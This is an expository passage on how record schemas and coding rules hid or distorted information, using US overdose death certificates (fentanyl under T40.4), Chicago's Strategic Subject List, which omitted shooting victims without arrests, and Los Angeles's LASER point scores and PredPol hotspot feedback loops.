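Analysts who had only the codes could still see that the epidemic was growing. In *Increases in Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths*, Rudd, Seth and colleagues reported that the death rate from synthetic opioids other than methadone rose by 72.2% between 2014 and 2015. They noted that this group includes fentanyl, so a careful reader had good reason to suspect it. Analysts could not tell from the code how much of the rise was due to fentanyl, which was a real loss but a much smaller one than missing the rise would have been.

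### Certificates that name no drug

Christopher Ruhm, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimated how far unspecified drugs had distorted each state's figures. *Batten's Ruhm*, a summary from his own school, the Batten School, reports that about half of the certificates for fatal overdoses mentioned an unspecified drug. Many of these also named a specific type of drug, but a fifth to a quarter of all the certificates listed only an unspecified drug.

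Ruhm used the certificates that named at least one type of drug to predict which drugs were involved in the other deaths. The prediction accounted for demographic differences and each county's social and economic conditions, according to Route Fifty's *America's Opioid Epidemic is Way Worse Than We Realized* (2017).

In 2014, Pennsylvania's death certificates recorded 8.5 opioid deaths per 100,000 people, but they specified a type of drug in only half of fatal overdoses. If opioids were equally common in the other half, the true rate would be about 17. Ruhm's more careful correction gives 17.8, which moves Pennsylvania from 32nd to 7th highest among the states.

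| State, 2014 | Opioid rank, reported | Opioid rank, corrected | Heroin rank, reported | Heroin rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 32 | 7 | 20 | 4 |
| Indiana | 36 | 15 | 29 | 19 |
| Louisiana | 40 | 21 | 31 | 20 |

Nineteen states moved by at least five places in the opioid ranking, and eight did in the heroin ranking. Nationally, the correction raised the opioid death rate from 9.0 to 11.2 per 100,000 and the heroin death rate from 3.3 to 4.0.

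Ruhm argues that these errors matter because federal policies often target the states that seem to have the worst problems. The study measured the error in the rankings and did not trace any decision that followed from it, though an official in Washington could plausibly have passed over a state ranked 32nd. Officials in Pennsylvania still knew how many people were dying of overdoses, because that total doesn't depend on naming the drug.

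Trends can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a state has 1,000 overdose deaths every year and half of them involve opioids. If its certifiers name the drugs in 50% of cases, the state reports 250 opioid deaths. If they later name the drugs in 90% of cases, it reports 450. Opioid deaths seem to have risen by 80%, although the actual number is still 500 a year.

Ruhm found that the reported figures considerably understated the growth of opioid deaths between 2008 and 2014 in Pennsylvania, Indiana, New Jersey and Arizona, and greatly overstated it in South Carolina, New Mexico, Ohio, Connecticut, Florida and Kentucky. These errors largely cancelled out in the national opioid trend, which The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, describes as similar before and after correction. However, the reported figures understated the national increase in heroin deaths by about 18%.

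In a later study covering a longer period, *Corrected US opioid-involved drug poisoning deaths and mortality rates, 1999-2015*, Ruhm (2018) estimated that opioids were involved in 39,999 deaths in 2015, compared with the official 33,091. The corrected figures were 20–35% higher than the reported ones in every year, though they sometimes showed slower percentage growth since 1999.

All these corrections assume that, after statistical adjustment, deaths with no named drug resemble the others. This may not be quite true. A coroner who finds a syringe beside the body might decide that a toxicology test is unnecessary, so opioids would be more common among the unnamed deaths than the correction assumes. A coroner might also be less thorough with an elderly patient who had taken several prescribed sedatives, which would make the correction too large. But the error in Pennsylvania's original figure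 is so big that a moderate bias in either direction would not change the main finding.

### Searching the original words

Ruhm's method cannot distinguish fentanyl from tramadol, because both are coded T40.4 in its data. NCHS was able to tell them apart because it had kept the certifiers' words. NCHS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a way to search those words in Part I, Part II and the box describing how the injury happened.

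The software searches for a long list of terms, including brand names, street names, abbreviations and misspellings. It maps each term to a standard name, so "COCAIEN", "COCAINE CRACK" and "COCAINETOXICITY" all become cocaine. This is entity resolution, the same problem as deciding whether Jon and John Hale are one person. The software also checks the context so that it doesn't count "NOT DRUG RELATED" as a drug death, or treat the name of a methicillin-resistant bacterium as evidence that methicillin killed someone. Finally, it groups related substances for publication.

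Garnett and colleagues used this method on certificates from 2017 to 2023. Fentanyl appeared in 27,542 overdose deaths in 2017 and 73,297 in 2023. Tramadol appeared in only 1,347 in 2017, so T40.4 had become a fairly good guide to fentanyl by then, although establishing this required the text search.

The search can also be applied to deaths from earlier years. *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Fentanyl, 2011–2016* (Spencer, Warner and colleagues, 2019) identified fentanyl deaths from as early as 2011. *Fentanyl Overdose Death Rates More Than Tripled From 2016 to 2021* (Tsai, 2023) reports an increase from 5.7 to 21.6 deaths per 100,000, based on a later set of searches. These figures can correct the history of the epidemic, but they came too late for a health department that needed to know in 2014 which drug was killing people.

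Keeping the text made this possible because nobody had to know in advance which drugs would matter. When a new drug appears, NCHS adds its names to the list and searches all the years again. The agency found that xylazine, an animal sedative, first appeared on death certificates in 2017 and was involved in 6,096 overdose deaths by 2023. Deaths involving bromazolam, a drug in the same family as Valium, rose from fewer than ten in 2020 to 1,734 in 2023. With codes alone, the agency would have had to create a category before the deaths occurred or ask coders to go back to the certificates.

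Someone still has to think of the right search term, as the sergeant on Mill Street would have had to think of "Okafor". Spencer and colleagues reduced this problem by using text analytics software to find further terms in the certificates. Finding terms is also easier because drugs have a limited number of names, and chemists and police laboratories usually know about a new one before NCHS does. A search for unknown witnesses would have no list of names to start from.

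However, the text search also groups drugs into categories. Its fentanyl group includes carfentanil, a much stronger relative, and norfentanyl, which the body produces as it breaks fentanyl down. The published totals don't separate these substances, but NCHS can change the groups because it still has the text. Outside researchers who use the final national data file can't do this because the file omits the text. According to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts for Specific Drugs*, the text stays in a live database that NCHS continues to update.

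### How much of the loss was the code list's fault

The differences between states suggest that certifiers left out the type of drug. Pennsylvania and its neighbours all used the same ICD-10 codes, so the code list cannot explain why half of Pennsylvania's certificates specified no type of drug. Poor data should vary between states in this way. A separate code for fentanyl would not have helped with these deaths, because a coder who reads "drug intoxication" has no reason to use it.

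The data schema, by contrast, grouped fentanyl with tramadol in every state, including those where certifiers ordered the right tests and recorded the results clearly. When a medical examiner wrote "fentanyl," the word reached Washington, but anyone who used only the codes could not recover it, because the schema gave both drugs the same code.

Policy also played a part. WHO members have to code deaths with the ICD, so the US could not replace it with its own list. But CDC's manual splits several ICD codes further for internal processing, for example to separate severe hypothyroidism from other cases, so a finer code for fentanyl would have been possible in principle.

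The cause of a missing drug is sometimes harder to identify. Garnett and colleagues report that some certifiers don't have enough space in their electronic registration software to list every drug that contributed to a death. A researcher who saw only the finished certificate would probably blame the certifier for the omission. In the "Used fentanyl and cocaine" example, the drug was lost because of a coding rule, not because of a failure by the certifier, the code list or the software.

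Better reporting has made the growth in fentanyl deaths look slightly steeper than it was. In 2017, 87.7% of overdose records had a code for a specific drug or class of drugs, compared with 96.0% in 2023. If fentanyl was as common in deaths without such a code as in those with one, the true totals would be about 31,400 in 2017 and 76,400 in 2023. That is an increase of 143%, compared with 166% in the reported figures. This rough calculation has the same weakness as Ruhm's, but it suggests that most of the increase was real. Garnett and colleagues write more cautiously that better reporting may explain part of some increases but is unlikely to be the only cause of the large ones.

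### What had changed by 2026

The greatest improvement is that certifiers now identify the drugs involved more often. The share of overdose records with no specific drug or class fell from 12.3% in 2017 (about 8,700 deaths) to 4.0% in 2023 (about 4,300), while total overdose deaths rose by half. NCHS also publishes counts for named drugs twice a year, and its figures from March 2026 still come from the text search.

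The codes for deaths have changed much less. CDC's 2025 manual still puts fentanyl in T40.4, and CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* still reports "synthetic opioids other than methadone" as a group. American hospitals use a separate version of ICD-10 for living patients. RACmonitor's *Drug Overdoses on the Rise as Top 10 Diagnoses Unveiled* lists that version's code for accidental fentanyl poisoning, T40.411. The American Osteopathic Association reports that the hospital version gained more than a dozen codes for skin injuries from xylazine in October 2025. Hospitals can therefore use a code specific to fentanyl when a patient survives an overdose, but the code for a fentanyl death identifies only the broader group of drugs.

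The United States has been slow to adopt the next revision, ICD-11. Skurka (2021), in *ICD Update*, told NCVHS, a federal advisory committee, that the country would have to adopt it for the underlying cause of death. The committee's *ICD 11 Overview* (2023) reports that by September 2023 WHO had stopped supporting ICD-10, but the US was still evaluating the new version. It adds that any change is expensive because the ICD is built into many kinds of software and processes. In March 2026 Garnett and colleagues still described ICD-10 as the system in use for American deaths. Even a much better list would be hard to keep current with drugs like bromazolam, which in three years went from almost unknown to one of the 15 most common drugs in overdose deaths.

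Nitazene deaths may now be hidden in the T40.4 total, as fentanyl deaths once were. If deaths involving nitazenes rose from 100 to 1,000 in a year, the total, which includes more than 70,000 fentanyl deaths, would rise by little more than 1%, or by less if some of those people had also taken fentanyl. The text search could find the increase if laboratories tested for nitazenes and certifiers wrote them down.

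Testing still varies between places and over time, and a laboratory's standard tests cover only substances chosen in advance. Part of the recorded rise in xylazine deaths may therefore come from laboratories starting to test for it. The body also turns heroin into morphine, so a certificate that names morphine may describe a heroin death. CDC's guidance tells certifiers to list only the drugs they believe caused or contributed to the death, so they can properly leave out a substance that the laboratory found.

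A text search can find a drug only if someone wrote its name on the certificate. If the certificate says "drug intoxication" because nobody ran a test, coding the death in ICD-11 will not identify the drug either.

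## Chicago police: a violence risk score that covered only people who had been arrested

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used a risk score for gun violence that left out victims they had never arrested. The police did keep the names of people with gunshot wounds, just as death certificates kept the word "fentanyl" when a certifier wrote it, even though the code did not include it.

### How the score worked

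The Strategic Subject List was a series of statistical models that the Illinois Institute of Technology built for the Chicago Police Department with $3.8 million in federal grants. A sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced it in January 2019. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), both models estimated the chance that a person would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or offender in a shooting, within 18 months.

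The last two versions used six inputs:

- how often the person had been the victim of a shooting
- how often they had been the victim of a serious assault or battery
- their arrests for violence
- their arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- their age at their latest arrest
- the trend in their involvement in crime

The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation. The police removed the names and sent the data to the institute, which calculated the scores. Police staff then matched each score to a person, which requires a code for each person.

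Scores went up to 500. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) inferred how they were calculated from a file the city had released without names. It found that scores fell by about 40 points for each decade of age. Being the victim of a shooting or assault raised a score far more than an arrest for weapons, drugs or domestic violence did, and gang membership had little effect. The 2019 model replaced scores with five tiers. The Chicago Police Department put the risk at 27–35% in the top tier and at most 1% in the bottom one.

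Everyone in the department could see the scores on a dashboard, and a crime-mapping program displayed them too. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The county sheriff's office had access under a data-sharing agreement, prosecutors sometimes received scores with case records, and the mayor's office got emails that sometimes indicated whether the people involved in a shooting had scores. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

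### The victim without a number

Chicago police fingerprint the people they arrest and give each person an Individual Record (IR) number, which stays the same for later arrests. The department told the inspectors that victims with no arrests received no score because victims have no such identifier on record. Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest had nothing to do with violence. By July 2018 the list held 399,412 people.

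Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) found the same gap when they worked with these records. They report in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* that a victim's record has an incident number but no number identifying the person.

Suppose police arrest Laura Finch for driving far over the speed limit, and in the same week a stranger shoots Paul Marsh, who has never been arrested.

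| | Finch (arrested for speeding) | Marsh (shot, no arrest) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | IR number | None |
| Risk score | Yes, perhaps a low one | None |
| If someone shoots the same person a year later | The next score can go up | Still no score |
| If police later arrest the same person for speeding | Already on the list | Gets a score, which can count the shootings |

A speeding arrest would put Marsh on the list without making him any more likely to be shot. Leaving out people who had never been arrested is especially odd because the Chicago Police Department ranked being the victim of a shooting as the most important input to its 2019 model.

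Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, counted 133,474 people in the released file with no arrest shown, which seems to conflict with the police account. The file may have left out some arrests, since the model used each person's age at their latest arrest. Either way, the list had very few people like Marsh. Only 823 of the 398,684 people in the file had been victims of a shooting, battery or assault and had no arrest shown.

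### How many victims had no arrest

How much the missing identifier mattered depends partly on how many victims were in Marsh's position. Kapustin, Ludwig and colleagues (2017), in *Gun Violence in Chicago, 2016*, found that 79% of homicide victims in both 2015 and 2016 had a prior arrest. The other 21% would be about 160 of the 764 people killed in 2016. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, report that 85 of 405 homicide victims in an earlier year, also 21%, had no criminal justice record.

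Most people who are shot survive, so homicides alone leave out most shooting victims. Heller and colleagues counted 3,381 people shot in Chicago, fatally or not, in the 18 months from April 2018. A third of them (33.4%) had no arrest in the previous 50 months and at most one earlier report as a victim. The police scored only people with an arrest in the previous four years, so at least a third of these victims would have had no score, unless the researchers failed to match some of them to their arrests.

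But some of that third probably had an IR number from an arrest five or ten years earlier, and would have had no score because of the four-year limit, which was a policy choice. If people who survived shootings resembled homicide victims, about a fifth of all victims had no IR number, and the time limit accounted for much of the rest of that third. The share may have been higher at times. Of 416 people shot during a few weeks in the summer of 2020, the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research (2021) could place only 214 in a network of people linked through suspected offences.

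The gap was also uneven. About three-quarters of the Black men who were shot had enough of a police record for Heller and colleagues to estimate their risk, compared with just under half of the women. A score based mainly on arrests would therefore have been particularly poor at identifying which women were in danger.

An identifier would not have helped predict the shooting of someone with no police record. In the same study, people with no recent arrest and at most one report as a victim had about a 0.01% chance of being shot in 18 months, compared with 0.7% for everyone else. The missing identifier therefore mattered most for people who had suffered violence repeatedly but had no arrests.

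The 3,381 people whom the researchers' model ranked highest included 14% of the shooting victims for whom it had made a prediction. If a fifth of all victims had never been arrested, and the model could have predicted their shootings equally well, it would have identified about 100 of them in 18 months. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the victims the model ranked highest had seven times as many arrests in the previous year as those it ranked lower, but warning even a few dozen people would have been worthwhile.

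### What the first list did for the people on it

If the list did not protect the people on it, Marsh would have lost little by being left off. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, evaluated the first version of the list, which estimated only the risk of becoming a homicide victim. Its two inputs were the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims, and the number of victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject.

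In March 2013 police headquarters gave district commanders a list of 426 people. The department refused to choose them at random, but many people with similar scores were left off because staff had adjusted the list by hand and given each district its own quota. Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people with arrests and at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and earlier police contact. The listed people still had higher risk scores on average, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

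| Outcome over the following year | Ratio, listed people to comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Any recorded contact with police | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after it was introduced, but the researchers found similar falls when they assumed it had started in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

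The increase in arrests for shootings is harder to interpret. It is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group, and the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine. The list might have led police to the right people, or to people who were merely easy to suspect. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects, although the model behind the list was built to find potential victims.

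It was a weak test of prediction because the police did so little with the list. Commanders received no specific instructions. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to visit the people on the list, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed them, and the other five did some of both. Only one district delivered formal warnings and offered social services with them. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders answered for crime in their areas, and the list never came up in more than two-thirds of them.

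Someone like Marsh probably lost little protection by being left off the first list, and received less attention from the police. The later versions might have been more useful to him, but the inspectors found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. By the time RAND published its results, the department was using version five. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that funded later work, reported early signs that a programme including the 2019 model had contributed to 13 months of falling gun violence. But the programme also set up new support centres in police districts, so the fall is weak evidence of the model's own effect.

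### Records, purposes or the grant

The grant probably does not explain why the score left victims out. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009) invited police forces to propose models of an individual's "risk of offending or victimization" and allowed any input measurably correlated with crime or public safety. The institute's *Chicago Police Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Project* (2011) records a main award to Chicago of almost $3 million, which should have left room for some work on matching victims' records.

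The first model's design better explains the early years. It depended on who had been arrested with whom, so it could not score anyone without an arrest, even someone with an identifier. But by version five the department had dropped co-arrest links from the inputs, and it still left out victims with no arrests.

Heller and colleagues found that 73.2% of victim records had no date of birth, so they had to link records by comparing names, addresses and other details. This risks attaching one man's shooting to another man with the same name. Partly for this reason, they left out people who had no recent arrest and appeared as a victim in only one report.

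But the police had already overcome part of this obstacle. Their models counted shootings whose victims had been arrested, so somebody must have been linking victim records to IR numbers. The department could have tried to give the other victims identifiers of their own.

The list's purposes may explain why it covered only people who had been arrested. According to Posadas, a police order described it as a ranking of "individuals with a criminal record", although it was meant to cover their risk of becoming victims as well as offenders. The department used the scores to help choose people for tougher prosecution and in its strategy against gangs. A gunshot victim with no arrests would have been of little interest for either purpose.

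The Chicago Police Department also used the scores for Custom Notifications, visits in which police and their partners warned people about the risks they faced and offered help. Marsh would have been a sensible choice for such a visit. The department could also consider shooting victims for a notification if prosecutors had dropped the case for lack of cooperation, which gave it another way to reach some people in his position. Officers also knew about victims from their ordinary work, so victims without a score did not necessarily go unnoticed.

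The missing identifier explains why victims were hard to include, and the department's interest in offenders probably explains why it never solved the problem. Heller and colleagues did include people with no arrests if they had at least two recent reports as victims, which shows that the records could support a broader model. But their aim also differed from the department's. They wanted to find people who might benefit from social services, so their work cannot show whether better identifiers alone would have changed what the police did.

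### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

The list also used arrests to measure risk. For several inputs, an arrest counted as if the person had committed the crime, even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them. Someone who received a Custom Notification could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if no court had ever convicted them of a crime.

Police also do not arrest most of the people who commit shootings. In the early 2010s, according to Heller and colleagues, fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. They chose to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting, because Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot injuries, so police learn of most of them. A model that predicts arrests for shootings partly predicts what the police will do. If a list makes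 officers more likely to suspect the people on it, the resulting arrests can make the list look accurate. Los Angeles had a related problem with patrols and point scores.

Arrests are still useful as an input. When Heller and colleagues removed each person's own arrests from their model, the share of its 3,381 highest-ranked people who were later shot fell from 9.5% to 7.7%. An arrest can be a sign that someone is in danger even if they are innocent of the crime, for example because they spend time with people who carry guns. Using arrests becomes a problem when an officer reads a high score as a sign of guilt.

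Combining victims and offenders in one category made that mistake easier. A score of 480 could belong to a young man whom strangers had shot twice or to one with several arrests for violence, and officers could not tell which from the number alone. Some police misunderstood who was on the list. The fifth version recorded 16.3% of the people it scored as gang members, but one district commander guessed that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. These are only two people, and the Inspector General attributed such confusion to poor training. The only training material for commanders dated from version three, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

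Senior officers also overestimated how much of the city's violence involved people on the list. In 2016 the police superintendent said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of it. The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20% of that year's gun violence, though they were still far more likely than the average resident to commit or suffer violence.

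Poor upkeep made the scores worse, and giving every victim an identifier would not have fixed that. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, although Posadas said in 2017 that they were recalculated every day. Someone shot in 2017 could therefore keep the score they had before the shooting, and someone arrested for the first time that year had no score at all. Inspectors also found records that listed criminal activity after a person's death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

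### After the models ended

The police stopped using the models on 1 November 2019. An Inspector General's advisory published in January 2020 recommended removing the scores from police databases, cutting off outside agencies' access and telling commanders that the models were no longer in use. An undated page on the department's website describes the 2019 model as if it were in use. The Custom Notification Program continued without the scores, and people referred to it in other ways could still face harsher charges.

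For any future model, the Inspector General recommended checking and updating the data, training staff, restricting access to those who need it, and evaluating each version soon enough to improve it. The Inspector General also said that a model should treat arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not, and that police should consider whether a score means someone is likely to be a victim, an offender or both. The Inspector General advised the police to consider "all available relevant data" but did not specifically recommend giving victims identifiers.

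Heller and colleagues describe a different use of police data in Chicago. A model closely related to theirs identified men at high risk of involvement in gun violence, and community organisations offered them a place in a voluntary programme. The researchers gave the police no information about these men. Outreach workers and staff in jails, prisons and parole offices could also refer men they knew, including some the model had not identified.

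## Los Angeles police: point scores, mapped zones and the records they produced

Los Angeles police also ranked people by risk, but some officers chose a person first and calculated the score afterwards. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one of its 21 areas in September 2011 and had extended it to 16 by 2018. LASER gave officers a list of people to watch and a set of zones to patrol. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, in which a doctor removes a tumour with little harm to surrounding tissue.

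The fullest account of how LASER worked is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Inspectors read the programme's documents, examined its database and visited eight areas that had used it for more than two years.

### From a contact card to a bulletin

Every day, analysts in each area read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, looking for violence or guns. A field interview card is a form on which an officer records meeting someone, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. When a name stood out, the analyst looked up the person's history in Palantir's software and other police systems, then added up points:

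- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years

In 2017 the department changed its scoring rules for guns and violence. Analysts now gave five points for each violent-crime arrest and five for each incident in which the person had used a gun, counting only the past two years.

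The 12 people with the most points became the area's "Chronic Offenders". Each area had to keep at least 12 people on its list, no matter how little violence it had, and others in reserve to replace anyone who went to jail.

The analyst could then use Palantir to generate a bulletin with the person's photograph, address, vehicles, arrests and recent contacts with police. Officers were supposed to see it at roll call and could open it in their cars. The approved template included a notice that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. The area's commander assigned officers to follow up, perhaps by sending a letter, checking that the person was obeying the terms of parole, or knocking on the door to offer help.

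### Scoring one man

The programme's documents never defined a "quality" contact. Staff told the inspectors that the term meant a card whose text mentioned a gun. The documents also did not specify which crimes counted as violent, who counted as a gang member, whether carrying a gun was the same as using one, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected.

Suppose an analyst is scoring Ray Dunn, a fictional man who is on probation and belongs to no gang. Police arrested him for robbery six years ago and for carrying a handgun last year. Officers have filled in eleven cards about him in the past two years, and four of those cards mention a gun.

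| Fact about Dunn | Original rules | 2017 rules, read narrowly | 2017 rules, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| On probation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robbery arrest six years ago | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrest for carrying a handgun | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Eleven contact cards | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 21 |

Two analysts working from the same records could reach totals 12 points apart under the 2017 rules, a bigger difference than two arrests for violence would make. About 59% of the people in the database had 25 points or fewer, so that difference could easily change who made the list. The software would have accepted either total, because the field stored only the number and not how the analyst had interpreted the rules.

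### Who was on the list

The department suspended this part of LASER in August 2018, when the database held 637 people. Staff had marked 234 of them as active by ticking a box. The database did not record when they ticked or unticked it, so the Inspector General could not work out how long a person had been on the list.

Only 255 of the records broke the score down by category. Of the people in those records, 44% had at most one arrest for violence, and about half had no gun-related arrest. These figures may understate some people's histories, since the 2017 rules ignored anything more than two years old and the inspectors worked out the number of arrests from the points. Still, the programme was meant for the most violent repeat offenders in each area, and many of the people on the list don't seem to fit that description.

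The form for entering a person had no field for race or ethnicity, so the inspectors had to look up each active person in other records to find this information. They compared the results with the department's arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| Group | Active list, 2018 (233 people) | Arrests for serious violence, 2012–2018 (82,808) |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 53% | 49% |
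| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |
| Men, all groups | 93% | 79% |

The Inspector General concluded that the list had roughly the same ethnic make-up as people arrested for violence. This is decent evidence that choosing people for the list did not add a large ethnic bias to any already in the arrests, but it does not show whether the arrests themselves were fair. The missing field mattered mainly because nobody at the department could answer the question with a simple search while residents were asking it in public.

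Many people on the list may hardly have noticed they were on it. Nearly 30% had no follow-up entries in the database, which held 2,250 entries for the rest. About a fifth of those entries record officers trying and failing to find or watch someone. Officers' attempts to make contact failed about 70% of the time. These figures are counts of attempts, so a few elusive people could account for many of the failures.

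Another third of the entries describe arrests. In most cases the inspectors could not tell whether LASER had led to the arrest or an analyst had simply noted it, because the form had no question about this. The department therefore could not use its database to find out whether the list was working.

### Filling in the form after the decision

Five of the eight areas the inspectors visited added people to the list through informal referrals, such as a patrol officer's suggestion. Three areas said they then calculated the points anyway, to enter the person in the database. Two areas did not use points at all.

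Suppose a sergeant mentions Dunn to an analyst, who adds him to the list and then calculates that he has 21 points. His record looks the same as if the scoring system had picked him out, and a commander who reads it later will probably assume that the points came first. Areas that filled in the form more carefully therefore left a worse record of how they decided whom to list. The records of the 112 people in the database with zero points were less misleading, since anyone could see that points had not put those people there.

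Staff often had good reasons for departing from the rules. Some areas had a bigger problem with burglary than with guns, and three of them listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Others stopped circulating bulletins, apparently because residents had objected. But headquarters could not see these differences in the database, and the Inspector General warned against judging LASER's effect on violence from areas that were using it against theft.

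The schema was probably responsible for only some of these problems. The vague definitions were a policy failure that a better form would not have fixed, and the differences between areas came from staff working around the programme. But in every area, the schema had no fields for why each person was included, when they were added or what each police action was for. The Inspector General recommended adding them.

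### Counting police time in a box

For the other half of LASER, analysts mapped shootings and other violent crimes and drew boxes around the densest clusters. Once the area's commander approved a box, it became a LASER Zone for at least nine months. There were 40 zones by December 2018. Trackers in police cars recorded how long each car spent inside a zone, which the department called "dosage", and a Palantir dashboard showed these hours beside the number of crimes.

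In 2018 the dashboard counted 138,498 hours, 51% of them from empty parked cars. The department argued that an empty police car can still deter crime, which seems reasonable on a shopping street. But police in three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, so every car parked there added to the total. These cars may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours. Excluding hours when cars were out of service, police spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone.

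The tracking also missed some of the work expected of officers under the programme. They were supposed to identify "Anchor Points", specific places they thought contributed to crime, such as a liquor store or a park. Three of the eight areas had chosen some outside their zones, and the system did not record time spent at those, although time in a police car park could count towards the total. A commander who relied on the dashboard would have had a poor idea of where officers were spending their time.

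The department also used PredPol, commercial software that marks small boxes on a map where crime is most likely in the next 12 hours. Two systems measured the time officers spent in these boxes. PredPol's system used the trackers, while Palantir's relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left. In the Devonshire area, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours and PredPol 901, while in Harbor, Palantir recorded 9 and PredPol 373.

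Records like these make it difficult to tell whether LASER reduced crime. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. An earlier report credited LASER with a fall in homicides from 36 to 16 in the first area to use it. However, the company that wrote the report had helped design the programme, and homicides in a single area can vary a lot from year to year.

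### Cards, links and people with no offence

For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years interviewing and observing people at the LAPD and organisations that worked with it. One officer told her that a person got a point for "every police contact", the broad reading that gave Dunn 21 points.

Brayne asked an officer why he stopped people with high scores. He replied that someone might be stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for failing to use a turn signal, and "that's two points". Officers could also start a conversation with a pedestrian who had done nothing wrong and fill in a card from the answers. Brayne argues that this creates a loop, in which a high score attracts police attention, the attention produces more cards, and the cards raise the score.

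The loop is plausible, but the Inspector General's figures suggest that it made little difference to most people on the list. Most had fewer than five points for contacts, less than they would get for a single violent arrest. It could have mattered a lot for the few who had between 20 and 45.

The back of a card also has space to list anyone who was with the person stopped. The software can link him to these companions, and to his relatives, housemates, colleagues and anyone named on his car's registration. Brayne describes a diagram in Palantir in which an officer clicks on a man with a high score and sees a web of such links. People can appear in the web without having had any contact with the police. Officers could ask for an alert whenever someone in the web came to the attention of the police or another government agency.

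A suspect's sister could appear on a Los Angeles officer's screen because she and the suspect shared a car, whereas in Chicago a missing identifier kept shooting victims out of the risk scores. LAPD and Palantir employees often told Brayne that the database included only people who had been through the criminal justice system, so some of them may not have realised how far its links reached.

Police searches became data too. One detective could see how often other officers had looked up a name in a national system, and he thought the count revealed something about the person. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he told Brayne. His inference is close to the inscription error Udekwu warned about, because the count measures only how interested the police have been.

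### What officers valued and what they resented

The links also helped police solve crimes. After thieves stole copper wire from three sites, officers searched licence-plate camera records for any car that had been near all three at the right times, and found the car involved. Before Palantir, staff had to search separate systems for criminal records, licence plates and traffic tickets. A detective in one area could now get an alert about similar robberies in another, which he might otherwise never have heard about.

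Many patrol officers were less impressed by PredPol. "I already know where the crime's at," a sergeant told Brayne, and most of the others said something similar. One captain responded by asking why those places still had crime if the officers knew them so well. Officers also disliked being tracked. Their union resisted the devices in police cars for so long that, on Brayne's first ride-along, an officer had to type in his location by hand.

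The maps still affected where some people went. One sergeant drove to a place he wouldn't otherwise have checked. He did not think of it as high in crime, but he found the location of the box odd and wanted to see what was happening there. Whether this was a good use of his time depends on where the predictions came from.

### Two districts and one extra incident

PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its model borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The predicted rate of crime in a box at time t is:

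λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum adds a boost for each past crime, which happened at time tᵢ. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω controls how fast it fades. The equation has no term for how hard the police were looking when they recorded those crimes.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this could mean for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly across the city. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly poor, non-white districts as elsewhere. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. Its predictions would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was about the same in both groups.

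They then simulated a year in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra incidents entered the next day's data, the algorithm's estimates of crime in the places it had already selected rose relative to elsewhere. No police force acted on these predictions, as the news organisation The Markup (2021) pointed out. But HRDAG, a research group that publishes the study, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because extra finds in the targeted places would make even initially representative records unrepresentative.

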